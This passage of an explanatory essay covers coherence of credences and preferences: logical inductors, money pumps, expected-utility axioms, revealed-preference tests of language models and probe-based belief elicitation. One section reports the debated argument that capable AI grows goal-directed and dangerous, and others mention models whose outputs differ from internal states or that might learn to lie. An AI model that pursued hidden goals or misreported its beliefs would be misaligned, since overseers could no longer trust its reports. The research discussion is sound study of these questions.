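
The algorithm lists every pair of a program and a time limit of the right form, so the list includes every efficient trader. A program that runs past its limit makes no trade that day. The algorithm runs a separate version of each trader for each budget of 1, 2, 3 and so on, scaling down trades that could lose more than the budget in some open world. It then adds the versions together, weighting trader k with budget b by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Trader k joins on day k, so the algorithm simulates only finitely many traders on any day.

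With these weights, the combined trader can lose at most 2. If some efficient trader exploits the prices, one of its budgeted versions does too. The combined trader receives a fixed share of that version's unlimited profit, and the others together can lose at most 2, so the combined trader also exploits the prices. The algorithm therefore only has to set prices that the combined trader cannot exploit.

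The day's prices are chosen so that they would not change under an adjustment that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the combined trader would buy and lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the trades, and therefore the adjustment, vary continuously with the prices. At these prices, the trader buys only sentences that cost 1 and sells only sentences that cost 0, so it cannot profit in any world.

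The exact solution may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n. The combined trader's total gain is always less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so it does not exploit the prices, and neither does any efficient trader.

The continuity requirement rules out a paradox that arises with sentences such as "my price today is below 0.5". If a trader could buy this sentence whenever its price was below 0.5 and sell it at every other price, no price would stop the trader from trading. A trader whose order changes continuously from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between.

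### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues prove each property by describing a trader that would exploit the prices if they lacked it. For example, they prove that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least 0.2 each time. It would never hold more than one share, so its risk would be limited.

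The limiting prices are coherent in Gaifman's sense. If a theorem's price converged to 0.9, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy the theorem every day, gaining about 0.1 each time. If φ and ψ excluded each other and the limiting price of "φ or ψ" was less than the sum of their limiting prices, a trader could buy "φ or ψ" and sell both φ and ψ. The payouts would cancel, as they did for the stock forecasts, and the trader would keep the price difference every day.

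The prices also become accurate before the proofs are available. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and Peano arithmetic can prove this for each input, by tracing the program's run, but cannot prove the general rule. The sentences "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" are quick to write, so their prices on day n tend to 1, even if the program would not finish running on input n until long after day n. The sum of the separate prices for 0, 1 and 2 on day n also tends to 1, whether or not the agent can predict the output. The same holds for any linear relation among truth values that an efficient program can list. For instance, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the sum of the seven prices tends to 3.

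The theorem that applies to the digits of π concerns pseudorandom sequences. A sequence of sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true sentences tends to p in every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule can select, even a rule that uses the agent's prices. (The full definition also allows rules that give sentences fractional weights.) If an efficient program can generate such a sequence and T can prove or disprove each sentence in it, the agent's price for the nth sentence on day n tends to p.

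Suppose the nth sentence says that a certain digit of π is a 7, and the digit's position grows so fast that nobody could compute the digit by day n. If the price of these sentences kept dropping below 0.08, a trader could buy shares at those times, limiting its risk by holding at most one share's worth of unsettled claims at a time. If the digits are pseudorandom, in the sense that about a tenth of the shares bought this way would pay 1, the trader would gain an average of at least 0.02 per share. So under that assumption, the price tends to 0.1. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that the digits of π are pseudorandom in this sense and don't prove it.

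Reasonable credences can have a poor track record. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on whether one very remote digit is even. An agent that can't predict the digits should have a credence of 0.5 in each sentence. But if the block of 1,000 turns out to be true, at least 90% of the sentences up to the end of that block are true. A stronger version of the theorem still gives prices near 0.5 here, because it tests only selections that leave enough time between sentences for the earlier ones to be settled.

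Logical inductors also come to satisfy a version of Reflection. On day n, the price of the nth sentence in a quickly written sequence is approximately what the agent expects its price to be on a chosen later day. This is a natural requirement for an agent whose credences change because it has thought for longer. But the agent doesn't trust its later prices unconditionally. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price on some future day is below 0.5, the probability the agent gives to the sentence being true and its price that day being at least 0.5 tends to 0, because the two contradict each other.

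### What the criterion leaves out

A logical inductor is not coherent on any day. A program calculates each day's prices, and no program can be coherent about Peano arithmetic, so someone with enough time to think could make a Dutch book against any day's prices. Each day, the algorithm above assigns a price of 0 to all but finitely many sentences, including many theorems.

The criterion doesn't even require the prices to be close to coherent on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days, so we could set every price on day 23 to 0. Since any finite history of prices could come before a logical inductor's later prices, nobody could show that an agent violates the criterion by examining a finite record of its credences. This is a serious limitation for a definition of coherence. The working definition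 applied to a set of states, so one could ask whether a person's credences in rain and no rain were coherent this morning, whereas the logical induction criterion can only classify an entire infinite history.

The theorems don't give a useful deadline, either, because they guarantee only that the error eventually falls below any chosen amount. No computable rule can give each sentence a series of deadlines by which, if it is a theorem, its price will be permanently above 0.99, above 0.999, and so on. If there were such a rule, we could use it to decide which sentences Peano arithmetic proves, which no procedure can do. We would search for a proof of the sentence and, at the same time, for a day after one of the deadlines on which its price was still too low. If the sentence is a theorem, the first search eventually succeeds. If it isn't, Garrabrant and colleagues show that its limiting price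 is below 1, so the price misses some deadline and the second search succeeds.

The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It simulates a growing number of traders and finds prices by trying one list of fractions after another. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use. They compare them with Ray Solomonoff's ideal theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but which influenced practical methods. A logical inductor has no method for choosing which questions are worth its computing time, so it doesn't resolve Savage's complaint that computing the digit might cost more than the prize.

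Gaifman also proposed that an agent that sees more and more cases of "every number has property F" should become certain of the generalisation if it is true. No agent can meet this requirement if a program calculates its successive credences and they become coherent in the limit. If a program never stops but Peano arithmetic can't prove this, a logical inductor always leaves some probability that it will stop, though it learns not to expect the program to stop within any number of steps that a computable function can specify.

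### Claims that no result will settle

In *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) object that the prices in logical induction depend on a particular formal theory. They argue that logical induction can't be used to explain why anyone should trust that theory, and that it doesn't use the connection between "there is an x such that P(x)" and the individual cases P(1), P(2) and so on. They want bets that depend on whether a claim is true, without requiring a formal proof.

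A bet on a claim is easy to settle if an observation could confirm or refute the claim. A ticket on "Bob will die" pays 1 when he dies. A ticket on "Bob is immortal" pays 1 immediately, and its owner has to return the money if he dies. But many claims can't be confirmed or refuted by observation. One example is "some number x is at least as large as every number y". Finding a candidate for x doesn't confirm the claim, because there are always more values of y to check, and ruling out a candidate doesn't refute it, because another might work.

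Considering only the numbers up to t and letting t grow gives the wrong answer in this example. The original claim is false, but the restricted claim is true for every t because t is at least as large as every number up to t. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that once claims can have four alternating layers of "there is" and "for every", no computable rule for revising the payout produces payouts that tend to 1 for every true claim and 0 for every false one.

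Their alternative is a game between a Verifier, who defends the claim, and a Falsifier, who attacks it. The Verifier names a finite set of candidates at each "there is an x", and the Falsifier names a finite set of challenges at each "for every y", until they reach a claim that someone can check directly. The winner receives 1, and the price of a ticket is what traders will pay to play as Verifier. The claim in the example is false, so the Verifier should lose, and does: the Verifier names some numbers and the Falsifier answers with a larger one.

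However, the price need not equal the probability that the claim is true. If a suitable x exists but nobody can find it, the right to defend the claim is worth little. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that traders in their market lack the usual incentive to trade until the price matches their credence. They relate what the market does measure to constructivism, the view in the philosophy of mathematics that showing something exists requires a way to find it.

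### Decisions and estimates without coherent prices

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an account of limited reasoning for agents that make choices. The agent faces a series of decisions, and each time it chooses an option and estimates the reward. It doesn't need a credence in every sentence. In the long run, its estimates must not be too high on average. A hypothesis is a program that recommends options and promises rewards, and the agent must consider every efficient one. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice, and may reject it only if the rewards fall short of the promises.

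Suppose each day the agent can take 0.05 for certain or a ticket that pays 1 if a new, remote digit of π is a 7. If the digits are effectively random, it learns to value the ticket at about 0.1 and choose it. If the certain payment were 0.15, it would learn to take the money. One way to build such an agent is to let hypotheses bid for control of each decision. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward, so a hypothesis that keeps bidding more than it receives eventually runs out of money. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh point out that the logical questions in Oesterheld's examples are all answered by a fixed time, because the agent has to receive its reward.

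This approach gives up coherence across all sentences and concentrates on claims that affect a decision. It also addresses situations where other agents may be predicting the decision-maker while it tries to predict them, which ordinary decision theory handles badly. But its guarantees are again about the long run, so they offer little help to someone who has to make one unfamiliar decision tomorrow.

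Mathematicians often make good estimates without waiting for a long record of success. Near a large number n, about one number in every ln n is prime. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². But if n is odd then n + 2 is also odd, which doubles this estimate. For one third of all n, neither n nor n + 2 is a multiple of 3, whereas independence would give 4/9, so we multiply the estimate by 3/4. Continuing with larger primes brings the overall correction factor to about 1.32. Each step gives a reason to change the estimate, but none proves how many such pairs there are.

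Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to make this kind of reasoning precise in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. They propose a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best estimate of the quantity. It treats quantities as independent unless given an argument that they are not, and new arguments can change its estimate. Their proposed coherence conditions include that the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates and that the estimator should respect proofs. They find no existing method that meets all their conditions, and leave open whether an estimator could accept good heuristic arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

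In a later paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano and other colleagues add that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Given the same arguments, it should estimate the difference between the true value and its first estimate as zero. This resembles Reflection, but it would apply to a single estimate and not only in the limit. They also consider testing whether an estimator's errors average to zero over a range of problems, and find obstacles to achieving this even in two fairly simple settings.

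## Coherence of preferences and plans

Someone deciding what to do needs preferences as well as credences, and preferences can contradict one another too. The standard example is a circle. Suppose an agent prefers a cookie to pizza, pizza to a carrot, and a carrot to a cookie. Numbers showing how much it valued each food would have to satisfy

value(cookie) > value(pizza) > value(carrot) > value(cookie).

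The agent's preferences don't meet the working definition of coherence, which requires a value function that fits all of them. No such function exists, because the cookie would have to be worth more than itself.

These preferences fail in the same way as the dinner host's beliefs. Any two of the three fit some ranking, so checking them in pairs doesn't reveal the problem. The host's beliefs could be consistent only if the number of "different" links around the loop was even. Here, the changes in value around the loop must add up to zero because the loop ends where it started, but the agent counts every step from carrot to pizza to cookie to carrot as a gain.

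### Paying to go round in a circle

An agent might shrug and say that its preferences don't come with numbers. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, answers with a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that together leave it worse off. Suppose the agent has a carrot and $10.00, and will pay up to 5 cents to swap a food for one it prefers. A trader makes three offers:

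1. Pizza in exchange for the carrot and 5 cents, which leaves the agent with $9.95.
2. A cookie in exchange for the pizza and 5 cents, which leaves $9.90.
3. A carrot in exchange for the cookie and 5 cents, which leaves $9.85.

The agent has a carrot again and is 15 cents poorer. After 66 laps it would have 10 cents left. In Yudkowsky's version, which uses pizza toppings, only one swap costs a penny and the other two are free, but the agent still ends up with its original slice and a penny less. He calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy does strictly better, which in the carrot example is keeping the carrot.

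The same thing can happen without an obvious circle. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples for nothing. She bought oranges for 4 apples each and sold them for 2 and 3, and no single exchange rate makes all three trades worthwhile.

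Yudkowsky also applies the idea to someone who would refuse to put a price on what he values. A hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as possible with $100 million. If he pays $1,000,000 for a transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three people, he could save more lives by moving the money. If no such move would help, there is some price per life such that he accepts every option that costs less per life and rejects every option that costs more, except for options too big for his remaining budget. He need not have a price in mind. If he accepts everything below $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, any price in between describes his choices equally well.

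One objection to the money pump, as to the Dutch book, is that a sensible agent would anticipate it. Suppose the agent with the carrot knows about all three offers in advance. It can predict that it would swap a cookie for a carrot, so accepting the cookie would leave it with a carrot. It prefers pizza to a carrot, so it buys the pizza and refuses the cookie. It has paid 5 cents for something it wanted, and the trader gains nothing more. Philosophers have designed more elaborate pumps for agents that look ahead, but they still argue about which assumptions those pumps need.

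AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) mentions another possible response, in which the agent could conclude that losing the money was good because each exchange was good. But the agent would then consider a carrot and $10.00 better than a carrot and $9.85 when comparing them directly, and worse when judging them through the chain of swaps. As with the Dutch book, the loss results from valuing the same thing in two ways.

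### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes

Avoiding circles is enough to rank a finite list of foods, but a ranking does not tell an agent which risks to take. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences between lotteries, which give each possible outcome a stated probability. Their theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
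- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the lottery is the same in both.

The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

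The utilities come from the agent's own choices. Suppose it prefers a cookie to pizza and pizza to a carrot, and we give the cookie a utility of 1 and the carrot a utility of 0. Continuity implies that some chance of a cookie, with a carrot otherwise, is exactly as good to the agent as pizza. If that chance is 0.7, pizza has a utility of 0.7. Now suppose the agent is offered a coin toss between pizza and a carrot. Independence lets us replace the pizza with the equally good lottery, which turns the coin toss into a 0.35 chance of a cookie. The agent must therefore turn down the coin toss if it could have a 0.4 chance of a cookie instead.

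The theorem takes the probabilities as given, assumes that the agent can compare every pair of lotteries, and does not involve losing money. Anyone who wants to show that rational agents maximise expected utility therefore needs a separate argument for each axiom.

Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. In Yudkowsky's adaptation of a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with only a 50% chance of being played. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first preference requires u($1 million) to be greater than 0.9 × u($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller.

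Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump with a switch. The switch starts at A, and someone is about to toss a coin. On heads the player gets nothing. On tails the player gets $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90% chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, the player prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million, and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the player prefers the certain $1 million and pays another penny to move the switch back to A. Compared with leaving the switch alone, the player loses one penny on heads and two on tails.

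A player who looks ahead would refuse to pay the first penny, knowing that they would only move the switch back to A later. They lose no money but end up with a 50% chance of $1 million, even though they prefer the 45% chance of $5 million that they could have had by leaving the switch at B. Yudkowsky grants that people may value the feeling of certainty itself and that this does not fit the formalism, but he doubts that a minute of that feeling is worth giving up a good chance of another $4 million.

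### Stored values and distant goals

A planning agent has to connect what it wants at the end with what it does now. John Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024), the source of the Fibonacci example, uses a game to study this connection.

The player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns, each of which applies one of four operations to the current number. From 23, for example, the player can move to 22, 23, 25 or 70. Only the final number earns points. The player can store the best final score available from each number at each turn, and these entries must satisfy equations such as

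V(23, turn 5) = the largest of V(22, turn 6), V(23, turn 6), V(25, turn 6) and V(70, turn 6).

This is a simple case of the Bellman equation, which underlies most computer planning methods. Suppose the four entries on the right are 40, 41, 38 and 90, but the entry on the left is 60. The table is wrong, because a player at 23 could move to 70 and then score 90.

We can say this without knowing how many points each final number is worth, because the points determine only the entries for the end of the game, while the equations for all the earlier turns depend on which moves the game allows. A system whose stored values break the equations therefore can't be relied on to maximise any utility function over final outcomes. Learned values can easily become inconsistent in this way. Wentworth gives the example of a person who keeps hearing that spreading some message is important, and comes to value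 spreading it whether or not this serves any of their other goals.

The equations have force only because nothing earns points along the way. If each move can carry a reward r, the equation becomes

V(s, t) = the largest value of r + V(s′, t + 1) over the available moves,

where s′ is the situation the move leads to. The entry of 60 is now easy to explain, since moving from 23 to 70 on turn 5 might simply cost 30 points. For any table of values, we can work backwards from the last turn and choose rewards that make every equation true. Wentworth concludes that coherence says something substantial about long-range planning but almost nothing about the pursuit of short-term rewards, which even the behaviour of a rock would fit.

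This makes coherence depend on what we assume the agent cares about. Many agents also fall between the rock and the single-minded planner. Someone might want to be out of debt in five years and also to deal honestly with people until then. That person will turn down a profitable fraud, so their choices will not fit any utility function over final bank balances, even though they are not confused.

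Wentworth also considers systems with no stored values, where we see only their choices. Suppose a system picks a cookie over pizza, pizza over a carrot, and a carrot over a cookie. If it chooses at random between equally good options, these choices are contradictory. If it can break ties in any way, the three foods could all have the same value. A few such cycles still allow for a goal about other things. But with enough of them, every outcome must have the same value, and a goal that ranks everything equally cannot guide any choice.

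### The coherence argument about advanced AI

Some writers on AI risk have used these ideas to predict how very capable AI systems will behave. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs the reasoning without endorsing it. Combined with Yudkowsky's essay, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If no probabilities and utilities fit an agent's choices, the agent is following a dominated strategy.
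2. A highly capable agent will not follow a dominated strategy that people could spot.
3. So to people, the agent will look as if it maximises expected utility.
4. An agent that maximises expected utility is goal-directed, meaning that it consistently makes certain outcomes more likely.
5. A highly capable agent with goals that differ from ours is dangerous.

In his essay, Yudkowsky defends the steps up to the one where the agent appears to be a maximiser. He cautions that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and that his examples are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not proofs. He refers readers to Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the proof.

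Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives conditions under which a utility function can represent an agent's preferences, but it does not show that agents who violate those conditions follow dominated strategies. Wald's theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent can already score the result of each action in each circumstance. Neither theorem shows that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything.

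Suppose an agent prefers a concert ticket plus $5 to the ticket alone, but has no preference between a pair of shoes and either of these. This is different from indifference, because if the agent valued the ticket and the shoes equally, it would prefer the ticket plus $5 to the shoes. The agent might swap the ticket and $5 for the shoes, and then the shoes for the ticket alone, losing $5. But it can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the ticket and $5, it would refuse the ticket alone and keep the shoes. It loses nothing, even though no utility function represents its preferences.

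Defenders of the argument can reply that agents with incomplete preferences waste opportunities. Suppose an agent cares about health and taste but cannot weigh them against each other. A coin toss will determine which of two trades it is offered. One trade adds 3 units of health and removes 1 of taste, and the other adds 3 units of taste and removes 1 of health. If the agent refuses every trade that makes anything worse, it gains nothing. If it commits in advance to accepting whichever trade comes up, it can expect to gain 1 unit of each. More generally, if an agent can randomise between plans, any plan that it cannot improve in both health and taste at once maximises some weighted sum of the two.

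Still, Thornley seems to be right about the theorems. An agent can adopt the better plan without permanently fixing how much taste a unit of health is worth, and it can use different weights in the next problem. Completeness was already controversial among economists. Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that it was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, even as a requirement of rationality.

The premise about capable agents also needs support, since being open to exploitation does not make an agent change. According to AI Impacts, an agent would reform itself only if it could detect the conflict in its preferences, which may be hard if the conflict lies in a logical relation among all of them. The likely loss would also have to be large enough to matter, and the agent would have to treat that loss as a reason to become coherent and be able to alter its own preferences.

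Training could also push agents toward coherence from outside. *Agency and Coherence*, a short speculative essay, quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that selection gradually removes habits such as trading five apples for two oranges and then the two oranges for four apples. The essay adds that this pressure grows once there are coherent agents to exploit incoherent ones, and that most machine learning models are trained without such agents present. A reader's comment on the essay points out that coherence also has a disadvantage. In a race between an agent that never makes a mistake and one that takes 1% less time per step but has a 1% chance of a ruinous mistake at each step, the faster agent wins more often than not if the race is no longer than 68 steps. Its chance of avoiding a ruinous mistake for 68 steps is 0.99⁶⁸, which is just over one half.

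*Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues from experience that the predicted kind of agent is unlikely. Humans and other animals are intelligent, but nobody can predict their behaviour well by assuming a single fixed utility function. They seem to have many values that influence them only in some contexts. In the comments, one reader replies that such an agent may still resolve the conflicts it notices among its values without ever becoming a maximiser, because becoming one would mean rewriting those values. Another replies that it could instead build a separate maximiser, as people may be doing now.

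### Does maximising utility mean having goals?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects to the step from maximising expected utility to being goal-directed. As Grace explains his argument, any behaviour maximises some utility function. For a creature that just twitches on the ground, we can define a utility function that gives 1 if the creature does exactly what it in fact does after each possible history of the world, and 0 otherwise. The creature maximises this function. Going in circles would not show that its preferences are inconsistent either, since it may have wanted to. Similarly, someone who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where they started with less money, but the airline has not used them as a money pump.

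If "maximises expected utility" can refer to utility over whole histories, it rules out no behaviour, so it cannot imply danger unless all behaviour is dangerous. Wentworth closes this gap by considering only final outcomes, but the theorems do not require an agent to care only about those. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* says Shah's argument is technically sound but misses an important connection between the axioms and goals. One candidate for that connection is simplicity. The utility function for the twitching creature is as long as a complete list of its twitches, so it is useless for predicting them. A complete list of a chess program's moves would also be enormous, but "it tries to win" is a short description that predicts a great deal about them.

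Grace accepts that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour but thinks compatibility is the wrong question, because coherence can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely. She also argues that whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has, not on whether an observer can invent preferences that would make its behaviour coherent. She compares two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy to sit there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. Both cars are stationary, but only the second is likely to drive off once the couple resolve their conflict.

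In her AI example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. The assistant might have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it really wants the user to have a good membership and to keep their money, and is weighing these goals inconsistently, it has a reason to change.

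Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. If an agent sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting the exact history of trades it happened to make. It will also stop working against itself, so it will push harder towards whatever it wants. But Grace presents these as guesses and says that nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years. And a system that has only tendencies to behave in certain ways, with nothing like preferences, may not be under this pressure at all.

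These objections leave a much weaker argument than the original. If a system already has preferences about distant outcomes, incoherence will waste some of its effort, and any process that rewards results will tend to reduce that waste. Whether a system has such preferences depends on how people build and train it.

### Testing choices for a hidden utility function

The theorems have a more modest use as tests. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) starts from representation theorems, by which behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective would explain it. In de Finetti's theorem, for example, the objective is a probability distribution. Because the condition is necessary and sufficient, a set of answers that passes the test cannot fail any other test of the same standard. The tester needs only the model's responses to invented problems, not the correct answers.

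The axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern concern every possible lottery, whereas a tester sees only a finite number of choices. Sydney Afriat solved this problem for shopping in 1967. Suppose a shopper with 10 to spend makes these choices:

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Basket chosen | Cost of that basket | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 apples, 4 oranges | 10 | 8 |
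| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 apples, 2 oranges | 10 | 8 |

In week 1 the shopper could have afforded the other basket with 2 to spare, so the choice reveals a preference for the first basket. In week 2 the choice reveals the opposite. Afriat's condition, which economists call the generalized axiom of revealed preference, forbids this. If a chain of choices reveals that basket A is at least as good as basket B, then when the shopper chose B, A must not have cost less than B. By Afriat's theorem, choices meet this condition if and only if they can all be explained by a utility function in which more is always better.

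To find such a function, we look for a number u for each basket and a positive number λ for each week, the value of an extra unit of money that week. Week 1 requires u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁, because the second basket was 2 cheaper, and week 2 requires u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Each basket would have to be worth more than the other, which is the same contradiction as in the cookie example.

Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly choices fail. It counts a comparison only if the rejected basket would have cost at most a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The penalty is 1 minus the largest e at which the contradictions disappear, which here is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The shopper could have bought the same fruit over the two weeks for 16 instead of 20 by buying each basket in the other week, so the fraction of spending wasted is also 0.2. The measure can miss a violation when a rejected basket costs exactly as much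 as the chosen one, but Andrews proves that this has probability zero if the tester draws prices at random from a continuous range and the shopper always spends the whole budget.

Andrews also surveys tests of language models. Chen and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, budgets to divide in problems about risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average score on Afriat's measure was above 0.997 in every area, higher than people score in similar experiments. However, the test was fairly easy, because there were not many budgets and each problem had only two goods. With two goods, any longer circle of preferences comes with a contradiction between some pair of choices. Wen (2025) found that models met Afriat's condition much less often when a prompt told them to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist.

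Tests based on expected utility have produced mixed results. Tak and colleagues (2026) found that language models widely violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, though they did substantially better when they reasoned more before answering. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed that circular preferences in language models can be exploited by actual money pumps. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), however, found that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that some of the goals this revealed were unappealing. Later stress tests by Ajayi and colleagues (2026) found substantial remaining incoherence, so Andrews regards the claim that coherent values emerge with size as contested. Mazeika and colleagues' findings also illustrate Andrews's warning that passing every test shows only that a model has some objective, possibly a terrible one.

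### Coherent beliefs without coherent goals

Coherent beliefs do not guarantee coherent preferences. The agent with the carrot could have perfect credences about everything, because its circular preferences involve no uncertainty. Coherent beliefs also do not supply goals. A forecaster may assign coherent probabilities to every possible result of an election without caring who wins, and a system that predicts the world very accurately need not act on its predictions.

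In 1954, Leonard Savage gave axioms for preferences between actions with uncertain results, without assuming any probabilities. An agent whose preferences satisfy them acts as if it had coherent credences and a utility function. An agent with a goal therefore has a practical reason to make its credences coherent, at least about matters that affect the goal. But no program can be coherent about all of arithmetic, and the best choice may depend on a calculation the agent hasn't done.

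An agent's beliefs and preferences can also seem coherent separately but be incoherent together. Suppose a trader sells tickets that pay 1 if it rains on a certain date and tickets that pay 1 if it stays dry. One day an agent with 10 to spend buys 12 rain tickets at 0.60 and 7 dry tickets at 0.40. The next day, with no new information about the weather, the agent has 20 to spend and buys 14 rain tickets at 0.40 and 24 dry tickets at 0.60. These choices pass Afriat's test, because the agent could not have afforded the second set on the first day. But unless the agent enjoys risk for its own sake, the first purchase makes sense only if its credence in rain is at least 0.6, because it bought more rain tickets than dry ones at that day's prices, and the second makes sense only if that credence is at most 0.4.

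Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a condition in 2015 that detects this sort of conflict. Andrews shows how to turn it into a continuous penalty, but says nobody appears to have applied such a test to language models. The closest result he reports comes from Yamin and colleagues (2026), who asked models for probabilities in decision problems and compared them with the models' choices. The stated probabilities did not fully explain the choices.

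## What counts as a belief of a learned model

When a model's stated probabilities don't fully explain its choices, as in Yamin and colleagues' study, either its states are incoherent or the stated probabilities are a poor record of them. Researchers can't use the definitions of coherence to determine which, because the definitions all assume that the agent's states are already specified, and a neural network has no list of its states. A language model uses a huge number of fitted weights to turn a text into probabilities for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers need an elicitation method to assign beliefs to it, and different methods can give different results.

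### Answers, probabilities and probes

The simplest method is to ask the model a question, such as whether sparrows have feet, and count its answer as its belief. This works for any model that people can talk to, and asking for a percentage gives a credence. But the model may decline to answer, and a plain "yes" could mean near certainty or only a slight preference over "no".

One can also look at the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. These are probabilities that certain words come next, not credences in propositions, so some rule has to connect the two. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, propose

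credence in P = a/(a + d),

where a is the total probability of all the ways of agreeing after the question "Is it the case that P?", and d is the total for all the ways of disagreeing. Suppose a model gives 0.54 to "yes", "sure", "indeed" and so on, 0.06 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.40 to replies that avoid the question. Its credence is 0.54/0.60, or 0.9. In practice, the words "yes" and "no" alone may give a good enough approximation. The rule doesn't count "I am quite sure that P" as agreement, because we may want to check whether a model that claims to be sure really has a high credence. Hofweber and colleagues also warn that the rule covers only beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, so it won't work for a model that has learned to lie.

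A probe is a small, separate classifier that uses a model's activations (the numbers it computes along the way) rather than its answers. Researchers run many true and false statements through the model and train the probe to tell the true ones from the false ones using only the activations. In an example from *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023), a model gave a high probability to "yes" when asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, but a probe gave a different result. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) used a probe to choose among 30 answers a model generated to the same question, and found that it could pick out the correct answer even in cases where the model tended to give a wrong one.

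Researchers train these probes to predict what is true, which may differ from what the model believes, so a correct probe and a wrong output do not establish that the model knew the truth and said something else. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared methods of recognising correct answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Probes scored 0.80 to 0.94, while methods based on the model's output probabilities scored 0.44 to 0.64. The paper explains the gap by proposing that the model confidently asserts the misconception, so its output reflects what it believes rather than what is correct. If so, the probe's higher score is a reason to doubt that it measures belief. The probes' advantage was also confined to questions of this kind. *Cognitive Dissonance* attributes many of the mismatches it found to different routes to a prediction within the network, rather than to an intention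 to say something false.

### When the methods disagree

Suppose a model gets three questions about sparrows. Its credence is 0.7 that a sparrow is a bird, 0.7 that if a sparrow is a bird then it has feet, and 0.6 that sparrows lack feet. If it always gives the more probable answer, it says "yes" to all three, and these answers are inconsistent for the same reason that Macaw's were. But the credences are coherent, because they fit this distribution:

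| World | Probability | It is a bird | If a bird, it has feet | It lacks feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bird with feet | 0.4 | true | true | false |
| A bird without feet | 0.3 | true | false | true |
| Not a bird, and without feet | 0.3 | false | true | true |
| Total probability of "true" | | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

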